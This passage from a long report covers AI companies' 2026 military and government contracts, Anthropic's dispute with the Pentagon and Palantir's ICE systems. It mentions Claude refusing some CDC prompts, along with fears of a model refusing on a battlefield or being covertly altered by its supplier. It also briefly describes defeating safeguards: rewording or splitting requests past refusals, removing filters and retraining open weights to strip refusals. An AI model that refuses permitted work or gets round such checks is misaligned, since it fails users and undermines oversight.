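The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, named the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and said that any use by them would require a separate contract modification.

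### Why a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little

If a contract prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal, it gives the supplier little more than the right to end the contract when the government breaks the law.

The trade in personal data shows how much surveillance the law allows. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers buy and resell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but military and intelligence agencies buy comparable records from brokers without a warrant. Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its reasons for considering these purchases constitutional, and that no independent court has ruled on them.

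His example is US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans without naming any of them as a target.

Until recently, the amount of data gave people some protection. If an analyst needs an hour to reconstruct one person's habits from location records, doing the same for a million people would take about 500 analysts a year. A language model can do much of this work in a small fraction of the time. Anthropic had argued in its own negotiations that the law had not kept pace with AI's ability to aggregate public data, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026).

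OpenAI's amendment addresses purchased data, which makes it much better than the original text, but Laperruque doubts that it would stop the prayer-app purchase. The government usually says it collects Americans' data incidentally while looking for something else, so it could deny that the collection was "intentional" or "deliberate" even when it knew in advance that Americans would be included.

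He also questions what "surveillance" means in the contract. The government has long maintained that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds, and it has defended the FBI's searches of Section 702 material on that basis. If the Pentagon read the contract the same way, it could use OpenAI's model to profile people who had visited certain websites, or to prepare threat assessments before sending troops to an American city.

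On this point the wording favours OpenAI more than Laperruque's doubts suggest. The amendment covers the "procurement or use" of commercial data, and the word "use" would add little if the clause covered only collection. A judge could reasonably read it as banning a search for a particular American. But a judge would rule on the question only if OpenAI learned of the search and sued, or if the government sued. The department's lawyers would interpret the clause first, possibly in a classified opinion, as the President's lawyers did for the NSA's programme in 2001.

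Laperruque calls the exclusion of the intelligence agencies meaningful, because they buy so much data and the NSA has a history of collecting Americans' records in bulk. He asks how the exclusion would apply to a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or to a task that another part of the department runs at an excluded agency's request. OpenAI could also agree to lift the exclusion, and the public might never learn of a change that covers classified work.

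### OpenAI's case for its safeguards

OpenAI argues, mainly on technical grounds, that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It runs the model only in the cloud, so the department has no copy to install on its own devices. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model, and says it can independently check whether the department crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the department, and cleared safety researchers also take part. The company criticises other AI developers for reducing these protections and relying on usage policies instead.

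A strict policy does little if the supplier cannot see violations, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200. A company that operates the system can refuse a request when a user makes it, instead of learning about the abuse later from a newspaper.

Cloud-only access protects less against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre can still rank targets for people or weapons elsewhere. Human approval may also be a weak safeguard. Laperruque cites Lavender, an Israeli system whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated.

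OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the clauses it has quoted, only Directive 3000.09 has a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may specify current versions of the other laws too, but current law already allows agencies to buy the data.

Laperruque was puzzled that the department was willing to sign, since it had just punished Anthropic for seeking limits on the same two subjects. Tom's Hardware called OpenAI's conditions "functionally identical" to Anthropic's, but Anthropic wanted its bans to hold even where the use was legal, whereas OpenAI's clauses mostly follow the law and leave any stricter limit to its engineers. The Pentagon could probably accept OpenAI's terms because doing so conceded no legal principle. If OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful task, the department could give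 the work to another supplier.

### The other classified deals of 2026

By then xAI had also agreed to supply its Grok models for classified work. Google followed in late April. Its contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose", and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* compared its language to the OpenAI and xAI deals. The agreement reportedly includes limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, though The Next Web described these limits as advisory.

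Google gave up the control over safety settings that OpenAI had emphasised. Its contract with the Pentagon requires it to help adjust those settings at the government's request, according to The Information, the technology news site that first reported the deal. For this reason, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the contract as more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but two months later the Pentagon agreed looser terms with Google.

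Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Few armies would accept a supplier's veto over an operation, and OpenAI's published clauses don't give it one either. The duty to adjust filters is the larger concession, because filters can stop a use without anyone at the company approving or rejecting an operation.

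About 600 employees signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, but this time he did not give way. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google told reporters it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" that supports national security. On the day the deal became public, Bloomberg reported that Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google apparently still declines to build some weapons, but it supplies a general-purpose model that officers may use in planning attacks.

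The suppliers for classified work that the Pentagon announced on 1 May also include Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models, but not Meta. Meta's Llama could still be used in classified work, because anyone with a copy can run it without Meta's help.

### How a company can enforce a limit

The contract is the cheapest means of enforcement, and it still applies on a classified network. It gives the company grounds to complain, stop service or sue if a customer breaks the terms. But the company can't act until someone tells it about the breach, and on a classified network that person may be committing a crime by doing so.

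A company can also train the model to refuse certain requests. The refusals become part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so they remain in place even on a closed network with no connection to the supplier. Users can often get round them by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. A supplier may also weaken them for the government. When Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for national security customers in 2025, it advertised that they refused less often when working with classified material.

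Suppliers have the least control over open-weight models, because customers can download the weights and retrain them to remove refusals. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that these models suit governments best because a government that holds the weights does not depend on "vendor policy". Meta can forbid a use in its licence, but it cannot switch off a copy inside a military data centre.

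Filters are separate programs that check a user's request or the model's answer and block what they recognise as forbidden. They are more flexible than trained refusals because the company can update them without retraining the model. But whoever runs the system can remove them, so they stay in place on a classified network only if the company operates them there or the contract forbids the customer to change them. OpenAI says it has kept control of its filters, while Google has agreed to change its filters on request.

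Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. One request to summarise a person's travel may be part of a lawful investigation, but ten thousand in a week may point to mass surveillance, which a filter that judges each request separately would miss. Monitoring requires records of use, however, and records from a classified network normally stay there, so monitoring mostly fails on such networks unless the supplier has cleared staff who are allowed to read the records.

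On-site staff can notice things no filter would catch, such as a unit using the system for a new purpose. But a few engineers cannot follow every user, and their main job is to make the product work for the customer. Secrecy rules also limit what they can tell their employer, as may have happened with Microsoft's staff in Israel. OpenAI's cleared researchers would be more useful if the contract gave them a protected way to report suspected violations to someone authorized to stop the service. OpenAI has not published such a provision.

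On a classified network, trained refusals are the safeguard that needs the least outside help to keep working. The other safeguards depend on access that the customer can grant or withhold, often through an integrator.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

Many federal agencies buy commercial products through General Services Administration (GSA) contracts, so GSA's standard terms affect suppliers far beyond the Pentagon. In March 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed a clause for AI purchases that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also bar systems from refusing to answer because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

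In this respect the draft went further than the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, which leaves the company's filters in place. Under the GSA's proposal, a supplier that trained its model to refuse a lawful request on ethical grounds might have broken the contract. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped both provisions and would instead give the government a licence limited to the contract's stated purposes and the product's commercially available features. Venable (2026), another law firm, noted that the original licence had caused much discussion.

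The GSA issued the final clause in a memo at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The final version very probably does not include the broad licence. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), a detailed account of what changed, does not mention the licence, and its return would have been the most important change since June. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final terms "a significant improvement", as quoted in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

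Dropping the licence matters because the final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The March licence would have given the government the right to any lawful use, so the clause would have cancelled a company's ban on, say, predictive policing. The final clause mainly protects government data. It overrides a supplier's terms on sharing that data, but usually would not conflict with a ban on certain uses. An agency can still negotiate broader rights in its own contract.

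A supplier must notify the government within seven calendar days of material changes that make a model's output more biased, weaken its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduce its performance or truthfulness. The rule partly addresses Wei and Shu's concern that a model may change after a government has bought it. A supplier that adds a new refusal may not have to report it unless the refusal counts as a loss of performance. The notice goes to the government, so the public may never learn that a supplier has weakened a guardrail.

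The clause may also make monitoring harder. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. Logs that would expose misuse fit that definition well. Cloud hosts, security staff and similar providers may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, and a contracting officer could decide that looking for violations of the supplier's own policy is unnecessary. According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns* (2026), an industry coalition had complained about the June draft, saying that contractors could not stop commercial AI companies from having people review content.

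The government can still put pressure on suppliers. It may test models for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, feared that this last phrase could become a pretext for rejecting suppliers. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems. An agency that dislikes a model's refusals can therefore stop using it without showing that anything is wrong with it.

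## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a refusal and its consequences

In early 2026 the Pentagon relied on one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. On 26 February Anthropic publicly refused to let the department use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

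### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

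Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public policy. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

In emails to the department defending the limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but it would make the one about surveillance more serious.

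Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model that the department has installed. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have had to learn of it from the press, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

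A contract clause has some force even when the supplier cannot check whether the customer complies. Officials and contractors who mean to keep their agreements will follow it, and a whistleblower can point to it. Anthropic also had some influence over later versions of Claude, because it could train them to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the public version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, but the Pentagon's lawyers later cited the episode.

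### The inquiry about the Maduro operation

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two limits. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

Michael later declared that, at a meeting that day, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably be alarmed at having to call a supplier in the middle of a mission.

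On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

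Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the work. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted the use, and he identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. Before the government punished the company, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

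A supplier that cannot see into a classified network has to ask its customers to find out how they use its product. The Pentagon treated one such question as a sign of disloyalty, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

### The memo and the deadline

In a section of a 9 January memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" terms be put in AI contracts.

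The argument with Anthropic then became public, though the private emails stayed polite. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism and gave an interview to The New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency.

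He said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The department would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. They make more sense as bargaining tools, and they would have affected Anthropic differently. Under a designation, Anthropic would have lost a customer but could have kept its limits, whereas an order under the Act would have compelled its assistance. The government would not have needed Anthropic to build anything, as the FBI had needed Apple to, at least until it wanted a new version, because the model was already running on the department's systems and the two limits existed only in the contract.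 Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act allows such an order.

On 26 February Amodei answered in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, the President posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that used it heavily, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

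A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page assessment dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a later hearing, describes the designation as unprecedented. According to Michael, the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought an approval role, acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned an operation. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed, Michael sent Amodei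 revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice the same day, but saw Michael's assessment only after going to court.

Civilian agencies followed the President's order within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury ended its use of Anthropic's products, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company.

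Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all business with Anthropic, and they interpreted the formal designation much more narrowly. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the Justice Department told the court that Pentagon contractors could keep using Claude for their other work. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department told them otherwise. But Hegseth never withdrew his post announcing the ban, so contractors had to guess which position to rely on.

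### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's political argument is that elected leaders, acting under laws that Congress passes, decide how the armed forces use their equipment. It holds that a supplier has no authority over lawful uses it considers wrong, and that the public cannot vote the supplier out. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, Anthropic should have sold Claude to the Pentagon without the limits or not at all.

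The department's technical argument concerns future versions of the model. Nobody can fully inspect a language model, and its supplier controls the training that shapes its behaviour. An installed model cannot change by itself, but the Pentagon will eventually have to replace it with a newer version. Government lawyers worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect the company's moral judgments. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

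Testing reduces this risk without removing it. Before deployment, the department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude on prompts that resemble real tasks. But testers find only the behaviour they think to look for, so a model might pass every test and still refuse in an unusual battlefield situation.

The government conceded that every AI supplier poses this technical risk, but said it no longer trusted Anthropic. A supplier with strong convictions about war has a motive for holding back that others may lack, and misjudging whether it will do so could get soldiers killed. Judges are also badly placed to overrule a defence secretary's prediction about which supplier might fail in wartime. The department said that dropping Anthropic's own contract would not have solved the problem, because other contractors had built Claude into their products.

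These are strong reasons to change supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. They give less support for calling the company a security threat, because a company that secretly planned to sabotage its model would be unlikely to announce which uses it opposed.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

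To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. The Pentagon argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that this refusal had nothing to do with speech.

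Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two limits had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance. Nobody in the government had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Government lawyers also said Anthropic could secretly alter its model regardless of the contract, which implied that signing it would not have removed the supposed danger.

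Anthropic could prove its case largely because the President and Hegseth had publicly announced the penalty and their reasons for it, much as Attorney General Pam Bondi had boasted about ICEBlock. Joseph Nacchio of Qwest also claimed that the government had punished a refusal, but he had no such announcement to cite.

Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required giving Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before the designation. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have corrected this mistake in time if the department had shown it the assessment. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March but had dropped it by 24 March.

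The designation before Lin rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted after becoming concerned in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, "or otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering secret acts, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly.

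The department had also skipped the law's safeguards. It did not tell Congress what milder measures it had considered. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. He said a reorganisation had given his office that job for AI.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and Hegseth's business ban set aside. She also held that it was entitled to an injunction against the agencies that had carried out the President's order. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled in favour of agencies that had taken no part. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

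### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth had issued a second designation under another law. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), it rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress required challenges under that law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed this against the military's access to AI during the war with Iran. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News' *US military confirms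 use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

The same D.C. Circuit judges ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. Outsiders had filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic, including ones from former military leaders and from employees of OpenAI and Google, and one for the department, from Thayer.

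The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive because the definition, in a line Bot Mutiny quotes, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had replied that it had no way to switch Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber".

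The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. The department had sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic had answered, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority concluded that earlier notice would have made no difference and that the need for speed justified hearing the company afterwards. According to Lin, the same court had required advance notice five weeks earlier for Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

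On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI.

### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed about the word "manipulate". The law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as also requiring deliberate subversion and deceit. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The online case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fit the definition. At the May hearing she had already called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios'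 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Henderson also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading may threaten OpenAI more than it did Anthropic, because OpenAI's filters can block a request, which denies the product's function much more directly than a contract clause does. The Pentagon accepted those filters and shows no sign of objecting. If it changed its mind, OpenAI's good intentions would be no defence under that reading.

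The majority's reading fits the literal words of the law, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and the definition does not attach "maliciously" to every verb. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. Henderson's reading also better explains why Congress listed sabotage and malicious functions, because the list adds little if any deliberate change that limits a product counts as manipulation.

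### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different designations under different laws. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
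| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Was advance notice required? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Could milder measures have worked? | The department never seriously considered them | It could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, so civilian agencies can buy Claude and defence contractors can use it in their other work.

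The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted, because both designations drew mainly on Michael's assessment. The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different measures. A dispute over one department's contract could explain the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, the only measure before the D.C. Circuit, but not the government-wide ban or the ban on private business, which Lin was also judging. Even so, one court read Michael's complaints about the press as central and the other treated them as incidental. The D.C. Circuit's view does not bind Lin, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

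### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors less certain of what could get them excluded.

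The petition was still undecided in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until the full court takes the case.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin gave her final ruling.

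### How quickly the Pentagon could replace Claude

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", but the Pentagon still relied on Claude for classified work. Within a week of the President's post, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The department missed that deadline, which fell at the beginning of September. When Michael spoke to reporters that month, about 90% of the classified work had moved and the department hoped to finish by October.

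Anthropic was therefore a chokepoint for a little over six months, and only for a government that wanted to switch suppliers without interrupting its work. New suppliers were available from the start. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" on the day of the ban, and xAI and Google agreed to similar terms. The rest of the phase-out depended on moving and testing software that the department and its contractors had built around Claude.

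Anthropic never used its position to stop the work. It had offered to keep Claude running during a handover, and it could not have shut down an installed model even if it had wanted to. Claude reportedly remained part of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, during the war with Iran, which began the day after the ban. The Next Web reported that in June Amodei did not know whether Claude had played any part in a strike on a school in Minab.

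Lin describes no attempt by the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refusal therefore denied the department advance permission for two possible abuses rather than stopping a known one, and the department then obtained looser terms elsewhere. The publicity may have had more effect than the refusal itself, since it helped draw the criticism that led OpenAI to amend its own contract.

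### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Hegseth's ban on private business threatened far more. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions or fears about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon by 50 to 100%, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

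The government answered that Anthropic's revenue and market value had grown since the designation. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force throughout. The growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it does not show that the company could have survived a ban on dealing with any business that sells to the Pentagon. Few firms could take that risk, and a smaller AI company with one large government contract might not survive even the narrower exclusion.

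Court rulings could limit the damage, but the measures had already served as a warning to others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI wrote that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Lin read the public announcements as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

### The government's interest in Mythos

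On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials on Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed how they might work together on the model. News reports around then said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

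Lin treated this cooperation as further evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. An innocent explanation is possible, since a government might trust a company's model to search for flaws in software, where people can check each result, but not to work in a targeting system, where a refusal at the wrong moment could be fatal. But the government's lawyers gave Lin no evidence to explain why the government wanted to work with a company it had called an unacceptable threat.

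## Palantir: the contractor between the AI model and the agency

Officers who used Claude on classified networks reached it through other companies' software. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning program from Palantir, a data-analysis company that Peter Thiel and others founded after the September 2001 attacks. Palantir's software connects an agency's separate databases so that staff can search them together, see the results on a map and act on them. The immigration agency ICE uses it to find people to deport, and the American armed forces used it to plan thousands of strikes on Iran.

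### How a usage limit gets lost

In such a system, a model company licenses the model, an integrator combines it with the agency's data in a product, and the agency's staff use that product.

| Layer | Example in Maven | What it controls | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Anthropic, until 2026 | The model's training and licence terms | Nothing on a classified network |
| Integrator | Palantir | Data connections, the instructions the model receives, the choice of models on offer | The system's design, and some of its use if its engineers work beside the staff |
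| Agency | US Central Command | The questions and what people do with the answers | Everything, including the logs |

The model company's terms apply to the agency only if the integrator passes them on or a separate agreement does. The integrator also decides how much context the model gets. A tool might send the model a page of text and ask for every address in it. The request does not show whether the agency wants to mail a letter or send armed officers, so a model trained to refuse surveillance work would have no reason to refuse.

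Outsiders may not know whose policy applies. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory of its AI uses. The inventory lists a Palantir service that uses commercial language models to summarise tips from the public for ICE, but it does not name the models.

### ImmigrationOS and ELITE

Palantir has supplied ICE with a case-management system since 2014. For years it stressed that it worked for the agency's criminal investigators, not for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch that deports people, but that distinction did not last. In April 2025 ICE awarded the company $30 million for a new platform, ImmigrationOS, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025).

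The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, drawing on ICE paperwork, says the platform helps agents choose and find people to arrest, tracks those who leave the country on their own, and organises the logistics of deportation. Palantir supplies the licences, engineers and hosting, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*.

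ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* reports that Enforcement and Removal Operations was using the system by September 2025, when ICE awarded a follow-on contract without open competition. ICE justified the award by saying that only Palantir could do the work. Agencies have an incentive to make this claim, since it spares them a round of bidding. But if it is true, Palantir is a chokepoint for American deportations and could slow them by declining to renew.

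The clearest picture of how the software guides arrests comes from a tool called ELITE. It maps possible deportation targets, provides a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and an official's testimony. ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that the data come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other agencies.

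Such a score can mislead people who act on it in bulk. Even if a score of 80 accurately reflects an 80% chance that the person lives at the address, agents who visit 100 such addresses will go to about 20 wrong ones, where the residents may be citizens.

The testimony came from a lawsuit over ICE arrests in Oregon. In February 2026 a federal judge there barred agents from arresting people without a warrant unless they had grounds to think the person would escape before they could get one. The map had shown agents where to go, but the software did not record whether they then followed the law on arrests.

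Palantir's immigration work has also spread to a second agency. *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company had begun building a system for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for visas and green cards.

### The Medicaid file

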